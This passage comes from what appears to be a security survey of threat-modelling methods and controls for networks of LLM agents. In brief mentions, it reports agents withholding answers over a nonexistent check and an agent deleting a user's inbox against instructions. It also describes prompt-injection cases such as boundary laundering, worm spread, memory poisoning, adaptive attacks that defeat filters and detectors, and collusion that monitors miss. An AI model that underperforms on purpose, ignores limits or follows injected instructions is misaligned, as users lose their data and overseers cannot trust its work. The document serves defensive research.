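Detailed new taxonomies may also be premature. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and looked more closely at 22 that tested attacks and published code, data or other materials. Most of these tests involved single agents, and fewer examined complex groups, long-running attacks or failures of whole systems. This sample leaves out studies that published no materials, so it doesn't measure the total amount of research. It does suggest that many proposed categories of network threat rest on fewer experiments than the familiar entries for prompt injection and tool misuse.

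## Which threat-modelling methods suit agent-to-agent systems?

A team can learn from a threat list that cascading failures exist, but it still needs a way to find out whether its own network could suffer one. A threat-modelling method specifies what to draw, which questions to ask about the drawing, and what to write down. If a risk has no place in the drawing, the questions probably won't uncover it.

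Five tests help to show whether a method suits a network of agents:

- Can it represent a message that acts as an instruction to the agent reading it?
- Can it follow an attack through several agents?
- Can it show that twenty accounts belong to one party?
- Can it find harm that happens without an attacker?
- Can it handle change over time, such as agents that join, recover or fall victim again?

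### STRIDE for each interaction

The team diagrams the system's parts and the data that moves between them. It then lists every interaction (a message with a particular sender and receiver) and checks each one against the six STRIDE categories. The output is a table of threats, each with the interaction it affects and a planned response.

In the earlier example of a £900 catering fraud, the reception agent sent a request to operations, and operations sent one to payments. These two interactions give the team twelve questions. Under spoofing, the team asks whether someone else could send a request in reception's name. Under elevation of privilege, it asks whether reception could use operations to obtain a payment that reception isn't allowed to order itself. This question can uncover the confused deputy, but only if the team remembers, without any prompt from STRIDE, that text from reception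 can steer the model in operations.

The work grows quickly with the number of agents. If 100 agents can all message one another, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 interactions and, at six questions each, 59,400 questions. Teams avoid this by grouping similar interactions and asking the six questions once for, say, "an agent reads another agent's post". But the analysis then leaves out how many agents there are and who owns them. A forum with 10,000 independent agents would have the same diagram as one where a single operator runs half of the agents.

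In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, Huang (2025) accepts STRIDE as a starting point but objects that it doesn't explicitly consider how agents in a shared ecosystem affect one another.

### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and works backwards. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. Under each goal, the team lists the ways to achieve it and marks whether the attacker needs all of them ("and") or any one of them ("or").

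Suppose the goal is to make the payments agent send a fraudster £900. One route is to steal the operations agent's key, with a 2% chance of success. The other is to deceive reception (10%) and have operations pass on the request unchecked (50%), which gives 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%

If operations starts checking requests against company records and passes on only 5% of false ones, the second route falls to 0.5% and the total to about 2.5%. The stolen key is then the main risk. Identifying the main risk is the most useful output of a tree, because it helps the team decide which step to block next. The 50% must be the chance that operations fails once reception has been deceived, which may be higher if both agents run the same model.

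An attack tree has no loops, so it is poorly suited to showing a worm that returns to an agent after its operator has cleaned it. An attack graph is more flexible. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls reception", and each arrow is a step that leads to another state. Several routes can pass through the same point, so an analyst can use the graph to trace an attack through a group of named agents.

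Attack graphs become unmanageable as the group grows. Twenty agents that can each be clean or compromised have 2²⁰ possible states, just over a million. Analysts often simplify the graph by assuming that attackers never lose what they have gained. But the simplified graph can't represent clean-up, which helps determine whether a worm dies out.

Attack trees and attack graphs both usually start from an attacker's goal, so a team using either would probably overlook harm that no attacker intended, such as a wholesaler running out of stock because of a rumour.

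### MAESTRO

Huang proposed MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) after reviewing six older methods, including STRIDE. A team using MAESTRO sorts the parts of its system into seven layers, then looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers. The team ranks the threats by likelihood and impact and plans a response to each.

Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, applied the layers to A2A. The table combines their description with examples from both posts:

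| Layer | What it covers in an A2A network | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The models that write messages and carry out tasks | Crafted input makes a model write a harmful message |
| 2. Data operations | Message contents and stores that agents search | Malicious content corrupts the data behind a decision |
| 3. Agent frameworks | A2A itself, Agent Cards and server software | An impostor publishes a false card |
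| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and networks | A flood of requests cuts agents off |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and monitoring | An attacker edits the logs to hide an intrusion |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins, access controls and privacy rules | An attacker takes over an agent that does security work |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Marketplaces and dealings between agents | False ratings promote a malicious agent |

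IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling* lists cross-layer threats such as supply-chain attacks, movement from one system to another, and cascades of misaligned goals. In an A2A network, an attacker might alter a registry (layer 7) so that clients download a false card (layer 3). The card's text could then mislead a model (layer 1) into releasing private data (layer 2). A reviewer who looked only at the registry might consider it a minor risk because it holds no secrets. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a code scanner whose developers use the layers to trace where a behaviour starts and how it spreads.

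MAESTRO's ecosystem layer makes it better than STRIDE at prompting a team to think about reputation. Huang lists 13 threats for this layer, including false ratings, altered registries and inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do. He also criticises older methods for neglecting collusion and harmful competition between agents, but his list for this layer includes neither.

MAESTRO has no built-in way to measure spread. Huang and Habler rate poisoned message data as a high risk and warn that it can spread rapidly, but a team would need another method to estimate how many agents it would reach.

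An online playbook based on OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) uses MAESTRO to organise the work. Its *Overview* describes a ten-phase process that includes classifying the risk, tracing how assets move, planning mitigations and assessing the remaining risk. It also highlights timing problems. If the result depends on which of two agents acts first, an attacker who can delay one may be able to choose the result.

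Much of the evidence for MAESTRO consists of case studies by people who used it. Huang, who created MAESTRO, co-wrote the analysis that applies it to A2A, and the likelihoods in that analysis are judgements, not measured rates. The playbook's *Case Studies* are plausible scenarios rather than real incidents. They are based on the OWASP guide and include an attack on an agent that handles expense claims. These scenarios help readers learn the procedure but can't show that it finds the threats that matter most in practice.

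*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) tested two threats on a working system, a single agent that monitored a computer network. Replayed traffic slowed the agent down, and altered log files corrupted its memory. The paper concludes that MAESTRO is practical for mapping threats. But these attacks also fit the STRIDE categories of denial of service and tampering, so they are weak evidence that a team needs MAESTRO's seven layers to find such threats. The paper's threat table also uses layer names, such as "perception" and "planning", that are not in MAESTRO.

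### STPA-Sec

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to study accidents in complex systems. She and William Young later adapted it for security as STPA-Sec. The method starts from losses that the organisation wants to prevent and asks how the system's own controls could allow them. It has four steps:

1. List the losses, and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them.
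2. Draw who controls what, and what information each controller receives.
3. Ask when each control action would be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might take that action, and write a rule that prevents it.

The wholesaler's loss is that shops can't get goods, and the dangerous condition is that orders exceed stock. Shop owners control their purchasing agents, which place orders with the wholesaler and read stock figures and news. An order can be unsafe in four ways:

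| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | An agent doesn't cancel its extra order after the rumour proves false |
| The action itself is dangerous | An agent orders an extra week's supply when stock is already low |
| The timing is wrong | Many agents order before the wholesaler updates its stock figures |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | An agent keeps doubling its orders after the shortage is over |

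Suppose 100 shops each normally order ten crates a week, and the warehouse holds 1,500. If every shop's agent orders an extra week's supply, the total is 2,000. Every agent has permission to order 20 crates, so reviewing permissions would not reveal the problem. The wholesaler could limit each shop to 15 crates until it has confirmed its stock, which would keep the total within 1,500. But someone could get around this limit by opening extra accounts, so a limit on total orders would be safer. Such a limit works whether the rumour is a mistake or an attacker's invention.

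The output is a list of such rules and the scenarios that make them necessary. STPA-Sec doesn't give the probability of a scenario, and the result depends on how well the team has drawn the control structure. The method is easiest to apply when one organisation can set the rules. On a public forum, thousands of operators control their own agents, new ones join every day, and nobody can make them all accept a limit on what their agents do.

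### Game-theoretic analysis

In game-theoretic analysis, the team lists the parties, the choices each can make, and what each gains or loses from every combination of choices. It then looks for an equilibrium, a situation in which no party would benefit from changing its own choice alone. The team ends up with the conditions under which a party would benefit from an attack or a betrayal.

Take an agent with a good record that could accept a large advance and never do the work. Suppose its operator earns £100 a month from honest jobs, with a 5% chance each month that the business ends for some other reason. The expected value of staying honest is

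100 / 0.05 = £2,000

If cheating would end the business, the operator has a financial reason to cheat once an advance exceeds about £2,000. But suppose the operator can start again under a new name and regain customers' trust after three months without income. Cheating then costs only the expected earnings of those months:

100 + 95 + 90.25 ≈ £285

Cheap new names therefore reduce the safe advance from £2,000 to £285, even though the ratings work as before. A marketplace could use such a calculation to decide how much customers should pay in advance.

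The method handles shared control well because it treats a party with 200 accounts as one player. It can also represent harm without an attacker. After a rumour, a shop that orders extra crates wastes money if no other shop stocks up, but a shop that doesn't may be left with nothing if every other shop does. Both situations can therefore be stable, and the warehouse empties when every shop stocks up.

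Game theory is less suited to messages that act as instructions. It usually assumes that players pursue their own interests, but an agent that has accepted a malicious instruction no longer pursues its operator's interests. The team can add prompt injection as a move with a certain chance of success, but it has to estimate that chance by another method. Agents may also misjudge their situation, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they held back their answers because of a check that didn't exist. An analyst who knew only the real rules of the test would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

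### Simulation

In a simulation, the team creates a population of agents, decides who can contact whom, introduces an attack or a fault, and measures what happens over many runs. This produces a range of results, such as the share of runs in which more than a tenth of agents fall victim. Simulation can pass all five tests, but only for behaviour that the team made possible in the simulation.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest a framework called NetSafe for this kind of test. It combines static measures of the network's shape with dynamic ones, such as how much agents' performance drops during an attack. They also describe a game with hidden roles, in which researchers measured how consistently each team's members voted together. A forum could measure voting in a similar way to look for agents under a single controller, though independent copies of one model may also vote alike.

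A single simulation run can be misleading. The worm in the earlier example, with a reproduction number of 1.2, dies out by chance about two times in three, so a team that simulated it once would probably see no outbreak. The chance of seeing no outbreak is still about 13% with five runs, and falls to about 0.03% with 20.

Repeated runs take a lot of compute if every agent uses a live model. A thousand agents that check a forum every half hour make 48,000 model turns in a simulated day, or 960,000 over 20 runs. Replacing the models with tables of measured probabilities, as Passaro and colleagues did in their study of shared conventions, takes far less compute. But an agent that follows a table can't do anything new, such as turning an internal service into a message board.

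### The methods against the five tests

The ratings below are judgements based on the steps in each method's procedure. "Partly" means a careful team can represent the risk, but with little help from the method.

| Method | Messages as instructions | Spread over several steps | Many identities, one controller | Harm without an attacker | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE for each interaction | Partly | No | No | Little | No |
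| Attack trees | Yes, as a step | Partly, along fixed routes | Partly | No | No |
| Attack graphs | Yes, as a step | Yes, in small groups | Partly | No | Partly |
| MAESTRO | Yes | Partly, without numbers | Partly, through false ratings | Partly | Partly |
| STPA-Sec | Yes, as a control action | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, especially timing |
| Game theory | Partly, as a move | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in repeated games |
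| Simulation | Yes, with live models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Simulation rates best in the table, but it is a poor place to start because a team must first know which risks to simulate. Teams usually learn that from a method that is better at finding threats than at measuring them.

### MAESTRO and STRIDE on the same payment protocol

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on version 0.2 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets a shopping agent pay on its user's behalf. The agents communicate through A2A and may use tools through MCP.

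AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. Users approve the final purchase if they are present; otherwise they sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent later signs the purchase. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the mandate since signing, but it doesn't protect the catalogues, tool results and messages the agent read when preparing the mandate.

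In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claimed in its terms that the purchase might need authorisation for up to $80. One of the user's agents should have caught the difference, but an earlier change to its instructions had made it too lenient. The user trusted the explanation and approved the higher limit. The merchant then charged $80, and every signature was valid. An attack tree would show these steps joined by "and", because blocking any one of them would have prevented the overcharge.

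The team divided a transaction into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records for disputes. It also defined five architectures:

- a single shopping agent dealing with a single merchant agent
- the same pair with separate tool servers
- groups of agents on both sides
- a marketplace that represents many merchants
- a tool server that buyer and seller share

Aviv and colleagues then used MAESTRO to look for threats from four kinds of actor: users, merchants, developers or operators, and outside attackers. They considered 11 attack surfaces, 18 capabilities and six goals, and identified 48 threats. Each entry records who attacks, where, with what capability and why. This format works well for fraud, but it does not easily accommodate unintended harm.

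#### What STRIDE found

The researchers ran STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once for each architecture. It received a description of AP2 but none of MAESTRO's terms or the 48 threats. The five runs produced 124 rows, each describing one possible threat. A different model then judged whether these rows covered each threat in the catalogue:

| Family of threats | Wholly covered | Partly covered | Missed | Total |
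|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what the agent understands | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Borrowing or faking authority | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Corrupting software or sources of trust | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Breaking links between steps of a transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hiding who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE found 32 of the 48 threats (67%) at least in part. It did best on authority, missing only one of nine threats, as expected given that spoofing and elevation of privilege are among its six categories. It did worst on accountability, missing four of seven, although repudiation is also a STRIDE category. In AP2, accountability often depends on facts outside a single interaction. For example, a marketplace may sign for a sale while one of its hidden merchants sets the price and handles the order. Each family has so few threats that one or two different judgements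 would change these rates considerably.

The 67% could be too high or too low. STRIDE-GPT received the same description of phases and security properties that the researchers had used for their catalogue, which may have increased the overlap. But a single automated run may find fewer threats than repeated runs or an experienced team would. The researchers checked the judging model's proposed matches by hand, but not the threats it marked as missed. Two outside specialists later confirmed that all 16 missed threats were valid and distinct from the ones STRIDE had found. They were not asked whether the model had overlooked a matching STRIDE row, so some of the 16 may not be real misses.

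A more basic limit is that the catalogue came from MAESTRO, so the study can measure how much of MAESTRO's list STRIDE finds, but not what MAESTRO misses. All 124 STRIDE rows matched something in the catalogue. That is mildly reassuring for MAESTRO, but the comparison would miss any threat that neither method prompted anyone to consider.

Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner to look for the threats in software. It combines source code checks, comparisons between the rules that different agents follow, and test attacks. On their own test system, it found 14 of 18 selected threats. One threat it never found was a chain of agents whose individually valid actions add up to a purchase the user didn't intend. The MAESTRO analysis had identified this threat, but none of the scanner's three techniques could detect it.

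#### The risk score

The team ranked its threats with AIVSS, an OWASP scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents. Under version 0.5, the score is

AIVSS = (CVSS + agent factors) / 2 × 0.97

CVSS is a standard measure of how serious a software weakness is, from 0 to 10. The agent factors are ten features, such as autonomy, tool use and memory, that each add 0, 0.5 or 1. The multiplier of 0.97 applies because researchers had demonstrated the attacks but had not seen criminals use them. For example, poisoning what an agent reads before it prepares a mandate has a CVSS score of 8.3 and 6.5 points from the agent factors:

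(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

A score of 7.0 or more counts as High, and eight of the 48 threats reached that level in at least one architecture.

The AIVSS formula gives little weight to the size of a group. In mandate replay, an attacker uses a valid authorisation more than once. If one agent does this, the CVSS score is 8.9 and the agent factors add up to 4.0, for an AIVSS score of 6.3, which is rated Medium. If several agents can do it at once, the factor for multi-agent interaction rises from 0 to 1 and the AIVSS score becomes 6.7, still rated Medium. But if 50 agents each reuse an $80 authorisation before anyone notices, the loss is $4,000 instead of $80.

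The increase is small because multi-agent interaction is only one of ten factors, and the formula then halves its contribution. This factor adds at most about 0.49 points, however many agents the attacker has.

Averaging also has an odd effect on familiar weaknesses. Replay would count as High on its CVSS score alone, but it becomes Medium because few of the agent factors apply. OWASP removed this problem in version 0.8, which treats the CVSS score as a minimum and uses the agent factors to fill part of the gap between it and 10:

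AIVSS = CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (agent factors / 10) × 0.97

This is the score before any reduction for existing defences. With the same factor totals, replay would score roughly 9.3 for one agent and 9.4 for several, though not exactly, because OWASP also changed one of the ten factors. Both scores are now Critical, but the difference between them is even smaller, and OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent. A team that cares about scale should therefore estimate the number of affected agents and the likely loss separately.

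#### Would other people give the same scores?

One person had assigned the original scores, so Aviv and colleagues asked eight others, half from universities and half from industry, to apply the same rules. Each rated 15 threats, and together they covered 25. Their ratings matched the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). Two raters who scored the same threat placed it in the same band 92.3% of the time.

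| Measure of agreement | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Same band, for pairs of raters | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |

AC2 and alpha both adjust for agreement by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Both also give partial credit when two raters choose neighbouring bands, which helps explain the very high AC2. Alpha is lower and much less certain. The bands are also wide. Medium, for example, covers scores from 4.0 to 6.9, so raters can disagree about several factors and still agree on the band.

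These results support the claim that trained people can apply the scoring rules consistently, but they don't show that the scores predict harm. All eight raters could agree that replay by a large group is a Medium risk because they all used a formula that gives the group's size almost no weight.

### Choosing a combination

The best combination depends on how much of the network the team can see and control:

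| Kind of network | Methods to combine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public forum | STRIDE for each agent's inputs and tools; simulation for spread; game theory for votes | An operator controls one agent, but the danger depends on thousands of others |
| Protocol-based network | MAESTRO for cards, registries and tools; attack graphs for delegation; game theory for ratings and payments | Requests cross several companies, and agents have money to gain by cheating |
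| Closed network | STRIDE for each interaction; attack graphs for routes between agents; STPA-Sec for accidents | One organisation can list its agents and change the rules they follow |

Nobody needs to apply every method to the whole network. An operator with one agent on a forum can't simulate all the others, but she can examine her agent's interactions and estimate spread with the reproduction number. The forum's owner has the data for a realistic simulation and can change the ranking or the posting limits in response to the results. In a marketplace, game theory deserves more effort as larger payments make cheating more profitable.

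MAESTRO is a reasonable checklist for any of these networks, but the evidence that it works better than STRIDE comes largely from the AP2 study, whose authors built both the catalogue and the test system. No complete public version of AP2 existed for them to test. STPA-Sec, attack graphs and game theory have longer track records in other fields, but their success with aircraft or office networks is only indirect evidence of how well they would work for agents that may follow instructions in the text they read.

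A fairer comparison would have outsiders plant faults in a network, choosing them without using any of the methods being compared. Separate teams would then examine that same network, each with a different method. Some of the faults should involve no attacker, because a test with only attacks would favour the methods that start from an attack.

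## Which controls reduce the risk?

No single party in an agent network has enough power to reduce every threat. An operator can cut her own agent's permissions but can't stop strangers from posting. The platform can hide a post from thousands of agents, although it can't see what they do on their operators' machines. Skill registries, model companies and the maintainers of agent software can act across many platforms, but usually more slowly.

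### Controls for the operator

#### Separating reading from acting

If one model reads strangers' text and can also use powerful tools, the operator depends on that model to ignore malicious instructions. Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern reduces this dependence by using two models. A planner receives the operator's request and chooses which tools to call without seeing untrusted text, while a reader processes that text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL, a system from 2025, implements this pattern. The planner writes a short program for the task, an ordinary software interpreter runs it, and the reader's outputs enter the program only as values.

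Suppose the operator asks for an emailed summary of today's forum posts. The program fetches the posts, has the reader summarise them, and sends the result to her address. A post that tells the agent to forward her inbox may mislead the reader, but the reader can't send anything and the planner has already fixed the steps, so the post can at most spoil the summary.

If the program pays an invoice, a forged email can supply a false account number without changing any of the program's steps. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin and permitted uses, and the interpreter checks the operator's rules just before each tool call. One rule might allow payments only to accounts in the company's records. The check is ordinary code outside the model, so clever wording can't override it, though a poorly written rule can still let an attack through.

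*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter. The planner also has to write its program before it knows what the posts contain, so the pattern is poorly suited to open-ended jobs. The pattern does not by itself stop a worm from spreading. If the task is to reply to posts, the reader drafts the reply and the program publishes it, including any malicious text the reader has copied.

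#### When protected agents talk to each other

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that a group of CaMeL agents can be unsafe even if each is safe alone. They asked three agents to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. One agent read the database, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

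The first two agents treated the instruction as data, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinator then put the summary in a request to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's wishes and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

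Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving planner never sees the data. They compared the options on a set of multi-agent tasks:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately may not be enough, even though the last two results are close. The standard attacks in the test probably seldom exploited the gap between agents, but an attacker who knew about the gap would. The agents also had no rules for their tool calls, and a rule against emailing strangers might have stopped the attack in the Slack example. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models.

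The design assumes a hierarchy in which each agent can trust the instructions of the agent above it. A public forum has no such hierarchy, so everything a stranger writes belongs in the data channel. This is safe, but the agent can then accept a stranger's request only if a rule from its operator allows it.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi and Gomaa, 2025) proposes a control for cases where agents of different operators have to cooperate. A filter on each side of the conversation passes only the information the task requires. A hotel needs a guest's travel dates, for example, but not their medical history. Across 864 attacks in three domains, the filters cut successful privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84% to 10% and security attacks from 60% to 3%, with no loss of task quality. The filters learn their rules from demonstrations in each domain, so they should suit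 hotel bookings better than a forum where agents discuss anything.

#### Checking each action

An operator can also have a second model approve or block each action. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this alongside security instructions and the dual-LLM pattern. In a coding task with a compromised agent, a monitor that judged each action in isolation and a guardian with a memory of earlier actions each cut the attacker's success rate by 60 percentage points. The monitor was a much weaker model than the agent it watched, so this control need not be expensive.

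Neither check measurably protected against agents that colluded. A likely reason is that each colluding agent's choice looks acceptable alone, and only the combination is harmful. None of the four defences worked against every kind of attack in the study. The attacks followed fixed templates, so an attacker who adapted to the monitor might do better even on the coding task.

#### Isolation, memory and configuration

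In the AgentWorm tests, a sandbox was the only defence that stopped every stage of the worm. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes running each tool call in a temporary container that can connect only to addresses the operator has approved. A deceived agent could then read a file but not send it to any other address. The design is theoretical, and it would also block legitimate websites until the operator approved them.

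Isolation does little against false memories that the agent is allowed to keep. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted an invented policy in an agent's long-term memory, and the agent kept refusing a harmless request in later sessions. An operator can reduce this risk by making configuration files read-only and requiring approval before outside text enters long-term memory. These controls slow the agent's learning and give the operator more to review.

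Rules can also disappear from an agent's context. Ying and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's entire inbox after she had told it not to delete any emails. The software had compressed a long conversation to save space and dropped her instruction. A ban on deletion in the email account's permissions would have survived the compression. However, the Cloud Security Alliance counts the same kind of compression as a defence against slow manipulation.

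### Filters and adaptive attackers

The cheapest defences try to make the model notice malicious text, or use a detector to remove it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 of them, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to misuse a model. Most had reported success rates near zero for attackers. Nasr and colleagues let the attackers keep revising their text in response to each defence, and most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. These are the results for eight that target prompt injection:

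| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
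| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences in the first row, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who together succeeded on every case in a selected set. Automated search succeeded on 69% of the same cases.

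These figures describe attackers with plenty of attempts and computing power, and the models date from 2025. A detector can still block crude attacks, which is useful on a forum full of them. It is much weaker protection against a worm, because the attacker needs only one text that passes the filter, and copies of that text will then pass at every other agent using the same filter.

CaMeL was not among the 12 defences, and five members of the team had helped to design it. Still, there is good reason to expect it to hold up better, because its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) supports this with a formal proof about a simplified agent with labels and a check on each tool call. The proof shows that, for the plan it examines, the agent's private notes stay hidden from the attacker however the reader behaves. Adaptive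 attackers would probably exploit whatever the rules overlook, such as a payment to an approved supplier for goods nobody ordered.

### Controls for the platform

#### Limits on accounts and posts

Posting limits reduce how many agents a compromised account can reach before someone notices. But an attacker can get around a per-account limit by running several accounts, as Zenity's researchers did on Moltbook. A per-owner limit would be harder to evade, though it requires the platform to know who owns each account.

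Charging for accounts also deters some attackers more than others. At £1 each, 1,000 accounts would cost £1,000, enough to deter a spammer but not a thief who expects to steal £50,000. Laboratory work offers little guidance on how much to charge. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works, examined 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems. None tested a network that strangers keep joining. In 42 of them the membership never changed, and in the other two the only new members were a limited number created by existing agents.

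#### Delaying or reducing exposure

A platform can show a new post to a few agents before showing it to everyone. In the earlier example, a malicious post compromises 0.5% of its 10,000 readers, or 50 agents. If the platform first shows the post to 200 agents, the post compromises one of them on average, and the platform can withdraw it before the other 9,800 see it.

The delay helps only if something reveals the attack in the meantime. The platform could run decoy agents with no real passwords or money and watch what they do after reading. With 300 decoys, the chance that at least one of them obeys the post is

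1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ = 78%

This assumes that the decoys react independently and are as vulnerable as real agents. If all 300 run the same model, they may all ignore a post that works on a different model. An attacker could also link to a harmless page and change it later. Delays also hold back useful posts, including urgent warnings about a malicious skill.

#### Tracking where a claim came from

A record of sources helps a platform recognise when several reports rely on one post and correct them all, as in Boots's experiment. *PropGuard* (2026) uses message history similarly. It searches for the part of the network where harmful influence spread, traces it to its source, and tries to repair the damage while leaving harmless messages alone.

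The record covers only what the platform can observe. Yang and colleagues conclude that such controls work best when every relevant message passes through them. If an agent rewrites a claim in its own words, or learns it on another site, the link to the source may be lost. Full records also reveal who talks to whom, which many operators would prefer to keep private.

### Detecting attackers from the interaction graph

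A platform can see the pattern of messages among all its agents, but no operator can. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to find malicious agents. After each round of conversation, it draws a graph in which each point is an agent and each line is a channel between two agents. It converts what the agents have written into numbers and attaches them to the points and lines. A neural network trained on labelled examples of attacks then estimates the chance that each agent is malicious. G-Safeguard cuts the suspects' outgoing links, so they can still read messages but can't send them to other agents.

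G-Safeguard was trained on groups of eight agents and used on groups of up to 80. In a group of 65, the share of agents giving malicious or wrong answers after three rounds was 51% without G-Safeguard and 12% with it. But when attackers used tools to mislead agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku, this share was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes tested. The system also acts only after an attacker has sent a message, when some agents may already have accepted it.

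Later systems address some of these limits. *BlindGuard* (2025) learns only from normal conversations, so it doesn't need labelled examples of attacks. *SAIGuard* (2026) predicts how a message would affect its recipients and can block it before delivery. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapted G-Safeguard to a recommendation system with separate agents for users and products, which is closer to a real platform than a small debating group is. G-Safeguard reduced the contamination of user agents in every case.

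#### False positives

A detector's value depends on how many honest agents it accuses. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, measured this for G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and their own system, AcMAS. They used stealthier attacks and tested two kinds of network: one where agents speak in fixed rounds and one where each works at its own pace. The ranges cover five attack scenarios:

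| System | Attackers caught, fixed rounds | Honest agents accused, fixed rounds | Attackers caught, own pace | Honest agents accused, own pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |

In tests where agents worked at their own pace, as they do on a forum, G-Safeguard did little better than chance, and BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than malicious ones. However, Xu and colleagues were testing rivals to their own defence, AcMAS, and the rivals' results varied widely between runs. AcMAS reads the internal activity of each agent's model, which a forum platform can't do when the model runs on an operator's computer or behind a company's service. The team left attackers who adapt to AcMAS for future work.

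*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) reports much better figures for a defence that checks messages and uses each agent's place in the network to estimate how far to trust it. The message check caught about 94% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 3.5% of harmless inputs. The whole system added about 31 milliseconds. These results also come from the designers' own tests.

Even that rate would cause trouble on a large forum. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are malicious, and a detector catches 94% of them and accuses 3.5% of the rest:

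| | Malicious accounts | Honest accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Accused | 94 | About 347 |

Only 21% of the flagged accounts are malicious. With G-Safeguard's best rates from the comparison (82% and 20%), the figure is 4%. A platform could reasonably use such a detector to slow an account's posts or choose accounts for a person to review, but not to ban accounts automatically.

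#### The cost of quarantine

Wrongly isolating an agent loses its messages and can also keep the group from finishing its task. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, five agents with different roles answered a question together. Isolating suspects reduced the share of tasks the group completed from 96% to 68% with G-Safeguard, and to 66% with BlindGuard. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) compared removing a suspect with steering it back to the task. Removal raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic but lowered it in coding. Steering raised coding accuracy by a smaller but steadier 2 to 4 points.

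A public forum can lose one poster to quarantine more easily than a small team can lose a specialist. But attackers can abuse a quarantine that strangers can trigger. If 20 complaints are enough to isolate an account, an attacker with 20 fake accounts can silence a competitor or anyone warning others about the attack.

### Controls for the wider ecosystem

#### Shared incident reports

An operator who discovers a malicious skill can delete her own copy, but other operators remain exposed until they hear about it. A useful report would identify the exact version of the skill, the accounts and web addresses involved, and what the agent did, so others could search their own records. Ying and colleagues' design includes a similar mechanism, which would combine local alerts with outside reports of vulnerabilities and update each agent's access rules, but they present no test of it.

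Reports also have to reach the people affected, since only they can cancel keys like the OpenAI ones exposed in Moltbook's database. Sharing reports has risks, though. Logs may contain private emails, attackers can use a published description of their attack to work out what to change, and a competitor might report a harmless skill as malicious.

#### Revocation

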